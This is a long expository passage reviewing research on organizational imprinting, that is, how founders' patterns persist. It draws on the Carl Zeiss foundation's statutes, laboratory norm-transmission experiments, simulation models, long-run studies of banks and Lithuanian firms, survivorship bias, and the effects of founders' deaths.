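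Better evidence comes from times when following the statutes was risky. In 1933 the Nazi authorities ordered the firm to replace the foundation's representative with a party loyalist and change the statutes to give him wide powers. The managers lodged a formal complaint, although the leading local Nazi politician had threatened them with a concentration camp. They still had to accept some of the changes, but the foundation reversed them all as soon as the regime fell. In 1947, when the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone first tried to nationalize the firm, employees petitioned for the foundation to continue in its old form. That attempt failed, but the authorities nationalized the firm the following year.

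Becker concludes that employees felt obliged to follow Abbe's rules, beyond any legal duty. Czapski had told workers in 1903 that they had to act as Abbe had written, whether they liked it or not. But employees also had a practical reason to defend the statutes, which covered their pensions, working hours, pay and leave. The petitions of 1947 may have had as much to do with these benefits as with loyalty to Abbe. Stinchcombe would have called this a vested interest. It could also have protected the rules about science, since they were in the same document as the rules about pensions.

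### How the foundation changed its statutes

Under its current statutes (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024), the foundation can amend a provision only if legal, technical or economic changes have made it impossible to keep, unworkable in the foreseeable future, or plainly contrary to the founder's intentions. The amendment can go no further than necessary. The two state ministers who run the foundation must sign it, and the authority that supervises foundations must approve it. Any employee and some of Abbe's descendants can sue to overturn it within twelve months of its announcement. Six sections, including those on the foundation's purposes and on amendments, can't be changed.

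If nobody sues, or the suits fail, the amendment legally counts as the founder's will. The statutes can therefore change considerably and still officially express what Abbe wanted. Anyone measuring how faithful the firm has been to Abbe has to compare it with the 1896 text, because the current text includes later changes.

The foundation has amended its statutes several times. A supplement in 1900 regulated donations to the University of Jena. After the war, an amendment gave the foundation a new legal seat in the West. The largest revision took effect in 2004, when the Zeiss and Schott businesses became separate stock companies. A smaller amendment in 2009 concerned an age limit, and another in 2024 dealt partly with how the two ministers settle disagreements.

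The Carl Zeiss Foundation describes the 2004 reform as deliberately tied to Abbe's original goals. That is a fair description of the foundation's broad purposes, since it still owns both companies and funds science. But the rules that protected science within the firm are weaker. The statutes' section on executive boards doesn't require a scientist, and Abbe's permanent ban on other kinds of business has been replaced by a provision that the companies should work mainly in fields that combine technology and science. The foundation companies gave every employee a copy of the 1896 statutes, and every employee must still receive the current version.

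### Two firms after 1945

American troops reached Jena in April 1945, but the town was to become part of the Soviet zone on July 1. Before leaving, the troops took 77 of the firm's most important staff to the American zone. According to *Recent Cases*, a note by the staff of a Vanderbilt law journal, the evacuees included the entire management board. The evacuees started a new company on an empty site in Oberkochen, in southwestern Germany. The old firm's patent documents and technical drawings had disappeared, and many of its employees were gone.

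In 1948 the Soviet authorities expropriated the firm in Jena, and the statutes lost their force there. To keep Abbe's foundation in existence, its western managers had to have his statutes amended. They obtained a decree from the state government in Württemberg that did so and moved the foundation's legal seat to Heidenheim. The West German parliament confirmed the change in 1967.

The split left two firms with the same past but very different surroundings. The western firm had experienced leaders but no factory, and sold its products in a market economy. The eastern firm had what remained of the old workforce and soon had to operate under central planning. Becker's evidence allows a comparison of the two firms on several features.

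| Feature | Jena (East) | Oberkochen (West) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and drawing offices | Included in the new structure | Set up again |
| Measurement department | Set up again | Set up at the very beginning |
| Research and development run by product departments | Central research and development departments from 1946 | Largely restored, and kept until mid-1966 |
| Scientist on the top board | Until the firm's last years | Throughout |
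| Abbe's statutes | Suspended in 1948, restored in 1990 | Kept, with a new legal seat |

A former head of research in Oberkochen wrote that the measurement department followed "the Jena template". When the firm resumed making eyeglasses, managers also kept its old standards and trained new workers to meet the most rigorous precision requirements, although looser ones would have been easier to meet just after the war.

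Decentralized research lasted less well. From the mid-1890s, the head of each product department was responsible for developing, making and selling its products. The firm began centralizing research in 1911 and 1912, and moved some research functions out of the product departments between the wars. By 1942 it was planning central research units for the postwar period, so the centralization at Jena in 1946 was not simply a result of Soviet control. In the West, department heads regained their broad responsibilities, although the firm also had some central units. Becker counts decentralization as an imprint because it was still visible half a century after Abbe's death, but it had been weakening for most of that time.

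### How alike the two firms remained

In 2000 the business scholars Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander published a comparison of the two Zeiss firms. In the mid-1980s, the western firm spent about 10% of its sales on research and development, and the eastern firm spent 7.7%, among the highest shares in East Germany. Four decades after the split, the two firms were still patenting in much the same technology classes. The correlation between their patents across these classes was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

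The firms stayed alike even though a market economy and a planned economy might have been expected to make them diverge. The statutes can't fully explain this, since they had no legal force in the East. Becker suggests that it helped that employees still felt bound by Abbe's rules.

However, two firms can have a correlation this high without being especially similar. Suppose patents fall into ten classes. One firm has 60% of its patents in the first class, 25% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Another has 50% in the first class, 15% in each of the next two, and the remaining 20% spread over three classes in which the first firm has none. The correlation is still about 0.95, mainly because both firms concentrate on the same class. Two optical companies with no shared history might well concentrate on the same class too. The correlation would be evidence that a common past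 had an effect only if the two Zeiss firms resembled each other more than either resembled other optical companies.

The firms also had similar reasons to work on the same problems. In the 1970s both were leading suppliers of lenses for chipmaking machines. These lenses must be extremely precise in both planned and market economies.

### What carried the pattern

In the West, the same people who had run the old firm built the new one, so the events of 1945 tested whether the pattern could survive the loss of its buildings and documents, but not a change of leaders. These leaders knew how calculation offices worked and had no obvious reason to try something else. In the East, many of the leaders had gone, but the research directors of the 1950s and 1960s had also started their careers before the split. Both firms could therefore rebuild much of the old structure from memory.

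A federal court in New York gave a similar account in *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1968). It found that the western foundation was a good-faith continuation of Abbe's organization, and that its officers, whom Zeiss had employed for life, had done everything in their power to follow his statutes. This supports the idea that people kept the founders' methods going. But the court was deciding which of two rival foundations was the true one, so the western side had a strong interest in showing that it had been faithful to Abbe's statutes.

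The retirement of the people from Jena would be a better test of persistence in the West. The western company kept the old department structure until mid-1966, about when managers who had been in their forties in 1945 would have been retiring. The timing could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the structure had depended on people who remembered Jena.

Efficiency is also a serious alternative explanation. A company that designs complicated lenses needs people who can calculate them, and a company that sells precision instruments needs to measure its parts. A new optical firm with no connection to Abbe might have set up similar departments in 1945, so the survival of these departments at Zeiss is weak evidence of imprinting.

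Becker chose the Zeiss company partly because some of its features had persisted through extreme disruption, and he then traced those features back to Zeiss and Abbe. This is a sensible way to find out how imprinting can happen, but it can't show how often founders' methods last at other firms. The sources may also exaggerate the founders' influence. Employees wrote the archived documents and decided which to keep, as Becker acknowledges, and much of the testimony about Abbe comes from his own pupils and assistants.

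The strongest evidence of imprinting would be a feature that Zeiss kept while comparable firms did something else. Decentralized research comes closest. Many other companies had central research departments between the wars, but Zeiss still didn't set one up, so efficiency is a less likely explanation here than for the calculation offices. However, decentralized research is also the feature in Becker's study that faded most clearly.

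## How newcomers take over a pattern they did not set

At Zeiss, people who remembered Jena rebuilt much of the old structure after 1945. In most organizations, though, members leave a few at a time, and each replacement has to learn the founding pattern from whoever is still there. Eventually nobody who worked with the founders remains, and newcomers learn the pattern from colleagues who learned it secondhand.

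A firm can make it easier for newcomers to take over its pattern by hiring people who already think as its members do. It can also socialize newcomers, which means teaching them, deliberately or not, how the firm does things. Some newcomers inherit a job whose duties and contacts somebody else settled years earlier, so they continue the pattern by doing the job.

### Hiring people who fit

Startups tend to end up with managers whose work backgrounds resemble their founders'. Beckman and Burton compared founding teams with the managers who later ran the same firms, up to the time the firms went public. The founders' work experience predicted the backgrounds of later top managers, and the management positions a firm had at the start predicted which ones it had later.

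Beckman and Burton also found that founding teams with narrow experience had trouble adding skills they lacked. Three engineers, for example, may know few sales directors and may not recognize a good one. Creating the position doesn't solve this problem by itself. They found that positions and experience were not interchangeable, so a firm can have a finance director and still have nobody who knows much about finance.

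These results show that early teams reproduce their own makeup, but not at which step this happens. Founders may prefer people like themselves, or people with other backgrounds may turn down the job or quit soon after.

The founding pattern seems to persist even after the founders, who do much of the early hiring, leave. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* used administrative data on US startups and found that they generally became less likely to change after a founder left. Founders may choose to leave when a firm has settled down, so the study also looked at founders who died prematurely. Startups changed less after these deaths too, especially when the death came during a recession, possibly because founders are unusually able to bring together the resources that a major change requires.

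This seems to conflict with the Stanford project, where firms no longer run by a founder had usually changed their employment model. But investors may have replaced some of those founders to bring about a change. A firm that loses its founder to a premature death, without anyone intending to change it, may just carry on as before.

### The mark left by a job's first holder

A position imprint is the lasting mark that the first holder of a job leaves on it. Suppose Tarn Instruments, the invented maker of laboratory scales, appoints an engineer as its first head of marketing. She writes technical notes for customers, ignores advertising and settles arguments about product design. Her colleagues get used to this. When she leaves, Tarn hires an experienced marketer. He has no advertising budget, and the designers keep asking him for technical decisions.

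In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), Diane Burton and Christine Beckman looked for this effect in the young Silicon Valley firms of the Stanford project. They compared the functional experience of each job's first holder (earlier work in areas such as sales or engineering) with what was typical for that job, then examined how quickly the successors left.

When the first holder of a job had an unusual background, all the later holders tended to leave at high rates. Successors stayed longest when their background was both normal for the job and similar to the first holder's. A successor could not always be both. At Tarn, for example, another engineer would resemble the first head of marketing but would be an odd choice by the standards of other firms. Burton and Beckman found that people who matched the first holder left at lower rates even when they broke with the outside norm. The researchers had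 expected the outside norm to matter more, since institutional theory holds that organizations benefit from doing what others regard as proper.

The high turnover after an unusual first holder is fairly weak evidence of an imprint, because a disorganized firm might both choose odd people for its jobs and drive their successors away. The finding that successors who resemble the first holder stay longer is stronger evidence, because disorganization would not explain it. Another possible explanation, though, is that the firm's product requires the unusual background. If Tarn sells mainly to engineers, it may always need an engineer in marketing, whoever held the job first.

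Departure rates measure how well people fit a job, not what they do in it. If misfits leave quickly, the people who stay will increasingly resemble the first person who held the job, which would preserve the pattern. But each departure also gives the firm a chance to redesign the job, and a new CEO may abolish one that four people have left in five years.

### Groups with an arbitrary founding norm

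Laboratory studies can rule out usefulness as the reason a pattern survives. An experimenter gives a small group an arbitrary norm, then replaces the members one by one until none of the original group is left. Researchers now also use this design with AI agents.

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the first well-known study of this kind in 1961. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. People who watched it alone reported about 4 inches of movement on average. Jacobs and Campbell then formed groups of two to four people in which all but one were confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters and reported 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgments, a new participant replaced one member. The confederates left first, followed by the ordinary participants.

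The ordinary participants at first went along with the exaggerated estimates. As the replacements continued, the estimates drifted back toward normal. Some exaggeration was still detectable four or five generations after the last confederate had left, but Jacobs and Campbell had expected it to last longer.

The norm lasted an even shorter time than "four or five generations" suggests, because a generation here means the replacement of one person. When the last confederate left a group of four, the three remaining people had all heard confederates give their estimates. Replacing those three took another three generations, so in a group of this size the norm faded soon after the last person who had heard it from a confederate had left.

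Each newcomer could see the light, and it did not seem to move 15 inches. Newcomers compromised between what they saw and what the others said, and the next newcomer heard the compromise. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan argued in 1971 that a norm might last much longer if people had no reason to abandon it. They had groups of three play a game in which the experimenter announced a target number. Without talking, each player picked a number, and the three numbers had to add up to the target. The original players learned a particular strategy, which was easy in some groups and difficult in others.

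Groups kept the easy strategies long after the original players had left, but gave up the difficult ones. The easy strategies were just as arbitrary, since a group could hit the target in many other ways. But no alternative was clearly better, and a player who switched alone would have spoiled the group's total. A norm that helps people coordinate therefore has an advantage over an estimate of a moving light.

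Later experiments had similar results. In one, groups of four repeatedly chose between word puzzles on red cards and on blue cards, and one color paid more. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations. The groups' traditions tended to move toward the color that paid more. Members taught newcomers the tradition with accurate information, myths and pressure.

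People also tend to copy more when they can't easily tell whether a new idea works. In another experiment, people built towers after seeing the designs of earlier builders. When the experimenters measured each tower immediately, scores improved steadily from one generation to the next. When they waited five minutes and tested the tower's stability before measuring it, builders found it harder to judge whether a new design would succeed. They copied their predecessors more, and each chain of builders developed a more distinctive style, with hardly any improvement in height. Many practices in firms resemble the delayed condition. For example, Tarn's managers may never find out whether requiring two signatures saves any money.

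### What an official title adds

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the moving-light task to test whether people preserve a norm better when it seems to belong to an organization. The first participant was paired with a confederate who gave high estimates of how far the light moved, then became the experienced partner of a new participant, and so on for three generations.

She varied only what she told them. Some participants thought they were simply working with another person. Others were told that they belonged to a model organization. A third group was told this too, and also that the experienced member held the office of "Light Operator". With no organization, the high estimates declined noticeably over the three generations. They declined less in the organization, and hardly at all when the experienced member held the office.

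Zucker also brought participants back about a week later, and those who had worked under the office still gave estimates closest to the original ones. They were the hardest to influence when a new confederate tried to persuade people to give lower figures. She had produced these effects with only a job title and a short explanation, without offering rewards for conforming or threatening punishment.

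In a later review, Zucker (1987) defined an institutionalized pattern as one that people treat as a rule, an external fact that does not depend on particular people or situations. This helps explain why the title worked, since a participant can discount a stranger's estimate as an opinion, but the Light Operator's estimate sounds like the correct way to do the task. It may also explain part of the position imprint at Tarn, where the designers treat the engineer's habits as part of the head of marketing's job.

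Three generations are too few to show how long such a norm would last. The task also makes the norm unusually easy to maintain, because participants are judging an illusion and nobody can check the answer. An office would probably protect a norm less well if following it visibly cost people money. But all of Zucker's conditions used the same light, so the office rather than the task must explain why the norm declined so little.

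When a norm fades, people return to what they would have believed without it. *Transmitting functions*, part of the documentation for the experiment software Dallinger, describes a study by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. Over time, the answers reverted to the learners' prior beliefs. In a firm, the equivalent of those beliefs would be the ideas about work that newcomers bring from their schools, professions and earlier employers. A founding pattern close to these ideas would need little teaching, but it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary practice.

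### A model of hiring, socialization and departure

In the laboratory studies, newcomers are assigned at random and nobody can quit. Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, include hiring and quitting in computer simulations of a formal model. Carroll thought that discussions of corporate culture relied too much on storytelling. He complained to Stanford GSB (2006) that "people can make up any number of stories" to justify a merger, such as that two similar cultures should fit together or that two different ones should complement each other.

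The model gives each member a number C between 0 and 1, which measures how closely that person fits the culture that management wants. A simplified version has three equations:

- Hiring: C₀ = m + h. A newcomer's fit, C₀, is the average among applicants, m, plus whatever the firm gains by choosing carefully, h.
- Socialization: change in C = r × [a(1 − C) + b(M − C)]. Managers pull each member toward the ideal value of 1 with strength a, and coworkers pull toward the organization's average, M, with strength b. The member's openness to influence, r, usually falls with time in the firm.
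- Departure: chance of leaving = p + k(1 − C). Everyone has some basic chance of leaving, p, and people who fit badly have a higher one.

Turnover can weaken or strengthen the culture in this version, depending on who leaves. If a share d of the members leaves with an average fit of L, and their replacements arrive with an average fit of C₀, the organization's average changes by d(C₀ − L). Suppose a fifth of the staff leaves and the replacements arrive with an average fit of 0.4. The organization's average rises by 0.02 if the leavers had an average fit of 0.3, but falls by 0.08 if they had 0.8. High turnover among misfits can therefore help preserve a culture, while losing a few well-socialized veterans can damage it.

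A culture can persist even when people leave at random. Suppose newcomers arrive with a fit of 0.4, where 1 is the ideal, and everyone who stays closes 30% of their remaining gap each year. The average settles at about 0.84 with 10% annual turnover and about 0.59 with 40%, still well above the newcomers' starting level. Rapid growth also lowers the average. A firm of 50 people with an average fit of 0.8 drops to 0.6 if it hires 50 newcomers at once.

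Harrison and Carroll conclude that entry, exit and growth are central to an organization's culture and have effects that researchers would miss if they studied only socialization. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison let every member influence every other and let the tie between any two members change with their similarity. Surprisingly, higher turnover strengthened the network of influence when influence depended on the cohort in which people had joined.

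Simulations can only show what follows from their assumptions. In *Shape up or ship out*, Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) ran more detailed experiments on a model of this kind to test when the published conclusions held. For founding patterns, the most important assumption is that management keeps pulling people toward the same ideal. The model leaves out how a new generation of managers learns that ideal. If each generation of managers understands it slightly differently, the culture could drift away from the founders' even while every employee fits it perfectly.

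Setting a to zero removes the steady pull from management and leaves only coworkers to influence one another. If everyone is equally open to influence, their effects on the average cancel out, and random turnover of 20% a year removes a fifth of the remaining difference between the firm and its newcomers annually. The decline is slower if veterans are less open than newcomers, because the newcomers then do most of the adjusting, but it continues unless something else, such as careful hiring or a written rule, stops it. Carley's *A Theory of Group Stability* (1991) uses a different model, in which interaction leads people to share knowledge, which in turn leads them to interact more. It reaches the compatible conclusion that groups that are stable in the short run can still lose their distinctiveness as new members join.

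### How quickly a pattern fades

A simple calculation, not based on data from any firm, illustrates how much small losses matter. The founding deviation is the difference between how the founders do something and how newcomers would otherwise do it. If each full generation of members keeps a fraction w of the deviation it inherits, wⁿ of the original deviation remains after n generations.

| Fraction kept per generation (w) | Left after 1 generation | Left after 5 | Left after 10 |
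|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose Tarn's founders answered customer complaints within 2 hours, while newcomers would naturally take 10. The founding deviation is 8 hours. With w = 0.8, about 2.6 hours of it would remain after five generations, so Tarn would answer in a little over 7 hours. With w = 0.95, it would answer in just under 4 hours.

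A generation here means the replacement of everyone in the firm, unlike a generation in Jacobs and Campbell's study. If that takes about five years, the Stanford project's typical gap of six years between founding and interview covers little more than one generation. The difference between keeping 80% and 95% of the original pattern each generation would be hard to detect that early. After ten generations, or fifty years, about 11% of the pattern would remain at the lower rate and about 60% at the higher one.

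A text copied without error, such as a founding charter or an AI agent's system prompt, has w = 1. But the calculation applies only to the words. Employees can ignore a charter or reinterpret it, so the behavior it was supposed to preserve can fade even when every copy is perfect.

The calculation also treats w as constant, although Zucker's experiment suggests that it depends on whether people see a practice as a personal habit or as part of an office. The value of w can also change over time. A practice may be fragile while people remember that the founders improvised it, and sturdier once nobody can imagine an alternative. If later decisions build on the practice, as in path dependence, w could even exceed 1 for a while. A single manager who dislikes the practice could also quickly reduce w to zero.

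Another simplification is that each generation receives one blended version of the pattern, whereas real newcomers can compare several colleagues. Henrich and Boyd (2002) show with a formal model that a population can preserve a trait accurately even if individuals copy it very inaccurately. Their result concerns discrete traits, which a person either has or lacks, such as requiring two signatures.

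Suppose, again as an illustration, that everyone at Tarn follows the two-signature rule, but a newcomer who learns it from any one colleague gets it wrong 20% of the time. A newcomer who watches five colleagues and does what most of them seem to do gets it wrong only about 6% of the time, provided the misunderstandings are independent. But if most colleagues have already dropped the rule, newcomers who copy the majority will eliminate it.

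## How long founding patterns last: evidence over decades and centuries

Because the Stanford project followed young firms for only a decade or two, claims about longer periods rest on other research, including studies of the Paris Opera, corporate boards in American cities, American banks, and Lithuanian firms founded under Soviet rule. All four studies report that something about the founding still mattered much later, but they differ in what lasted and in how directly researchers observed it.

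An old rule still in force is an imprint of a firm's own founding only if the firm has kept its own rule without outside pressure. Suppose a visitor to Tarn Instruments in 2020 sees that every purchase needs two signatures. Tarn may have kept its founders' rule. A rival founded in 2015 with the same rule must have got it from somewhere else, perhaps by copying Tarn. And if the banks that lend to instrument makers insist on two signatures, both firms would have the rule whatever their history. The visitor would see an old rule in force in all three cases.

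### Keeping a feature and copying one

The Paris Opera is the longest case. In 1669 Louis XIV gave the poet Pierre Perrin a royal privilege to stage opera in French. Victoria Johnson's *What Is Organizational Imprinting?* (2007) describes how Perrin combined two existing kinds of organization: the royal academy, through which the crown promoted arts and sciences, and the commercial theater, which lived on ticket sales. The result was an academy that sold tickets to the public, and it was still one when the French Revolution began 120 years later.

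During those 120 years, though, France still had kings who granted privileges and sponsored academies. The conditions that had produced the Opera largely remained, so its stability under the monarchy is weak evidence of imprinting. The Revolution is a better test because it ended theatrical monopolies in 1791 and abolished the royal academies in 1793, yet the Opera continued under a series of new names. Johnson's later book, *Backstage at the Revolution* (2008), attributes this survival to the identity the Opera acquired at its founding, as a uniquely privileged part of French culture.

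Johnson's account of the Paris Opera is plausible, but what survived was mainly the Opera's special standing with whoever governed France. Vienna and Berlin also kept their court operas going after their monarchies fell in 1918, so governments may simply like to have a grand opera house in the capital. Johnson studied only one organization, so she could trace how the founders' choices were made but could not estimate how much difference they made later.

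In *The Pressure of the Past* (2003), Marquis studied the difficulty of travel as a founding condition. Before commercial flights, directors could regularly attend meetings only at companies within easy reach, so companies tended to share directors with their neighbors. Marquis compared the networks that shared directors create among companies in American cities. Networks formed before air travel were still more local than those formed later, even decades after flying had become routine.

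This is a pattern among cities, whose companies change over time. Marquis argues that newer companies followed the example of those already there. A company founded in the jet age could therefore have a mostly local board, even though air travel would have let its founders recruit directors from anywhere. As with Stinchcombe's industries, the age of the pattern is little evidence of how long any one company keeps its founding characteristics. Older cities may also have had more of the clubs and charities where local executives meet, and these remained after air travel became common.

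### Ruling out surroundings that never changed

The break between past and present is clearer in American banking. Before 1978, banks could not do business outside their home states. Some states allowed statewide branching, some allowed only a single office, and others had a mixture of the two. In *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010), Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang asked whether the branching law where a bank was founded affected what it did once deregulation let it buy banks in other states.

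A study of about 25,000 banks that existed between 1978 and 2001 found that those founded where statewide branching was legal were over 43% more likely to acquire other banks, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). This increase is relative, so if 2 in 100 banks would otherwise have made an acquisition in a given year, the founding law would raise that to just under 3 in 100. The figure pools banks of very different ages, so it does not show how many years the effect lasts.

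Exaptation is a term from biology for a feature that arose for one purpose and later serves another. Bank of America was based in San Francisco and opened branches in Los Angeles early on. To run them from a distance, it set up a network of auditors, regular reporting, and common procedures for collecting debts and sorting checks. Marquis and Huang argue that banks skilled at managing distant branches could later use those skills to absorb the banks they bought. If so, an imprint can last while the behavior it produces changes completely, and a researcher who looked only for the old behavior would miss it.

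The details fit this explanation. Banks from states with poor roads and few cities, where branches would have been hard to run, made fewer acquisitions, as did banks from states where large organizations were unpopular. Marquis and Huang measured this unpopularity by the number of farms per person, membership in the Grange (a farmers' organization), and votes for Progressive candidates who campaigned against big banks.

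But most of these states presumably still differed after 1978. A state that had welcomed large banks in 1930 might have had more ambitious bankers in 1990, even at new banks. Marquis addressed this problem in an earlier version of the work, *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, by controlling for current conditions, and the effect of the founding law remained. He also found a separate effect of the founding state's wealth, so the branching result did not arise only because banks from rich states had more money to spend.

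Statistical controls can only remove measured differences. A more convincing test would compare banks founded in the same state shortly before and after it changed its branching law, since they would face the same later conditions but have been founded under different laws. It would also help to check whether banks that never opened a branch had the same advantage, which they shouldn't if it came from practice in running branches. Marquis and Huang describe the capabilities as "unobservable", so the link between the founding law and the later acquisitions is an inference, though a reasonable one.

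The collapse of communism changed firms' surroundings even more abruptly. Kriauciunas and Kale (2006), in *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change*, studied firms in Lithuania, which was part of the Soviet Union from 1940 to 1990. From lists of the country's largest companies, they picked the 195 founded in 1986 or earlier, and 67 of these answered a survey between November 2000 and May 2001. Managers rated how well their firm had adapted its know-how to a market economy in six areas, such as wages, marketing and quality assurance.

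Firms with a stronger "socialist market imprint" reported less success. Each extra point on the imprint scale was associated with a loss of about 1.8 points on a success scale with a maximum of 25. The estimated loss was about 2 points when a firm relied on its own know-how or that of other formerly socialist countries, but only about 0.6 when it hired help from the West. A separate measure of the legacy of socialist institutions, such as unions and employment rules, had no detectable effect.

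Nobody had measured the imprint when these firms were founded, so Kriauciunas and Kale inferred it from the reasons managers gave for changes they had made since 1990. The less importance a manager gave to quality, productivity and cost as reasons, the more imprinted the firm appeared to be. A firm could therefore have appeared imprinted by central planning because its costs were already low.

Managers' survey habits could also have produced much of the result. A manager who gave high ratings to everything would score high on success and institutional imprint but low on market imprint, because the researchers reversed the ratings only on the market scale. This habit could explain why the two imprint measures are negatively correlated (−0.46), which is odd for two legacies of the same regime. The researchers also counted skipped questions as the lowest rating, which similarly raised market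 imprint scores and lowered success scores.

Ten of the 67 firms were founded before Soviet rule. Kriauciunas and Kale included them, reasoning that nationalization had imprinted them again, and found that they did not generally differ from the rest. Nationalization may have been a second sensitive period, or the year of founding may have mattered little because decades of central planning shaped all the firms alike. Ten firms are too few to show which explanation is right, and the survey included no firms founded after 1990 for comparison.

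Even if the firms did carry a socialist legacy, it had not had to survive much turnover. Kriauciunas and Kale note that most Soviet-era employees and managers stayed with their firms well into the 1990s, and that socialist-era institutions were slow to disappear. The study is therefore better evidence that firms struggle to unlearn old methods within ten years than that their founding determined those methods.

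### The firms missing from the sample

Survivor bias is the error of studying only the organizations that lasted. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms founded in the same year, half drop their founding pattern within five years and the other half never do. Changing the pattern is risky, so 30 years later only 10% of the firms that changed are still in business, compared with 40% of those that didn't.

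| | Kept the pattern | Changed it | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms founded | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Firms alive after 30 years | 200 | 50 | 80% |

Half of the firms gave up their founding patterns, and most of those firms no longer exist. A researcher who visits only the 250 survivors will therefore conclude that founding patterns nearly always last. If the firms that kept their patterns had been the ones to fail, the bias would run the other way, and founding patterns would look less durable than they were.

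The best remedy for survivorship bias is to start from a complete register of new firms, record their patterns early and keep the failures in the data. Researchers can then estimate the hazard of change among firms that are still alive and still have the pattern, using data on every firm until it closes. This removes the bias fully only if the firms that closed would otherwise have changed at the same rate as similar firms that survived. Comparing the later failure rates of firms that changed and firms that didn't shows the direction of the bias.

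The long-run studies are exposed to survivorship bias in different ways. Marquis and Huang observed only banks open in 1978 or later, so those founded before the Great Depression had survived a period when thousands of banks failed. The Lithuanian survey covered firms that were among the country's largest almost a decade after communism. The firms least able to adapt had probably shrunk or closed by then, in which case the survey would understate how much a socialist past hurt firms. Historians study the Paris Opera partly because it has survived.

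### When a founder dies

If founders quickly build their methods into roles, rules and trained successors, their firms should be able to cope without them. Because founders can often choose when to leave, economists have tested this by studying firms whose founders died.

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), by Sascha Becker (not the Becker who studied Zeiss) and Hans Hvide, reports large and lasting losses of growth and profit after an entrepreneur's death. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used Norwegian tax records covering 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015. Becker and Hvide defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm when it started, and nearly 1,500 of them died. Small startups often closed, while larger ones tended to survive but with sales about 60% lower on average.

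*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), an earlier version based on several hundred deaths, found that the effects seemed larger in industries with more educated workers and more research spending. According to a summary of this work, most firms showed no sign of recovery four years after the founder's death. Before the deaths, the firms had performed no differently from similar firms, so business troubles are unlikely to have caused the deaths. The youngest firms suffered most, but even startups more than eight years old had a major setback, so they still depended heavily on their founders.

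A founder's death also disrupts ownership. Heirs may quarrel or sell, and a bank may stop lending, so the losses might have little to do with what the founder knew. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) helps separate these explanations because it also studies early employees, who rarely own any of the firm. It compares each of roughly 25,000 US startups where someone from the first-year team had died prematurely with a closely matched startup that had no such death.

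The death of an early employee reduced revenue and employment by roughly 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. The death of a founder did more damage, particularly to the firm's chances of survival. But firms recovered within two to three years when the person who died had joined in the second year.

This contrast is some of the best evidence that a firm's first year is special. Choi and colleagues argue that the first team develops the firm's norms, routines and unwritten know-how, much of which stays in their heads. But people who join a brand-new firm may differ from those who join a year later, for example in ambition. The contrast shows that first-year employees are harder to replace, but not how much of that comes from what they learned that year.

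### Lasting damage and lasting structure

None of these losses shows whether a firm kept its founding pattern, since a firm can lose half its sales without changing any of its rules, or prosper after replacing them all. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* found that US startups changed less after a founder's premature death. This suggests that a founder's death can both hurt a firm's performance and preserve its founding pattern, because the firm loses someone who could win customers and push through reforms.

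Suppose both of Tarn's engineers had died in 1995. Their customers might have left for good, because nobody else could design a scale to order. The two-signature rule would have survived easily, since it was printed on a form. Tarn would then have shown both lasting damage and a lasting structure.

Lasting damage doesn't prove that a firm is still missing something. Suppose two firms both grow by 10% a year. One loses 6% of its revenue when an employee dies, replaces that person perfectly within a few months and goes back to growing at 10%. Ten years later it is still 6% behind, although nothing has been wrong with it for nearly all that time. Firms can catch up, as they did after second-year employees died, but a permanent gap has more than one possible cause.

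The founder-death studies suggest that, for at least the first decade, many firms need their founders as well as their founders' methods. This weakens a common version of the imprinting story, in which a firm runs on its founders' methods without them. At Zeiss, Abbe spent years training successors and writing rules before he stepped back. A founder who dies unexpectedly at 45 has usually done neither, so these studies show what happens to unprepared firms and are weaker evidence about planned successions.

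### Persistence measured and persistence assumed

Imprinting research has grown much faster than the evidence of persistence over decades. Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015), in *What's Past Is Prologue*, reviewed 119 imprinting studies and complained that the field had become so fragmented that it "blurred our understanding" of what imprinting is, where it comes from and how it works. Favero and colleagues objected that many imprinting studies only correlate a founding condition with a later outcome, so the count of 119 overstates how often researchers have shown a founding feature to persist.

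Measuring persistence requires observing the same feature of the same organization at least twice, with a real change in its surroundings and members in between. The historical studies of the Opera and Zeiss do this, but each covers only one organization. The banking study has reliable records of the founding laws and the acquisitions, but it assumes that the skills connecting them lasted. The Lithuanian survey also assumes that imprinting occurred at founding.

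Recent work, including the 2025 Zeiss study, has not closed this gap. *How Imprints Transcend Era and Terra* (2026) describes an imprint that outsiders' memories help to preserve, so part of the pressure on those German firms comes from their present surroundings. To learn how much firms preserve on their own, researchers would have to find firms whose history outsiders have forgotten.

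## What happens when a founding pattern is changed

Founding patterns may last partly because organizations that change them are more likely to fail. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued this in 1984 as part of structural inertia theory, which holds that an organization's core features resist change and that trying to change them endangers the organization.

### Why change could be dangerous

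According to the theory, customers, investors and employees favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. A hospital, for example, needs to show that its doctors follow accepted treatments. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), who applied the theory to American airlines, explain that organizations achieve a stable structure by formalizing their goals and standardizing their routines. But this stability also makes them hard to change. When managers try to change an organization anyway, it becomes less reliable for a while and is most likely to fail during that period.

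Hannan and Freeman named four core features of an organization, from the hardest to change to the easiest: mission, form of authority, core technology (including employees' skills) and marketing strategy. They pointed out that a university changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extremely hard to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The curriculum largely determines which departments get resources and is central to what people think the university is.

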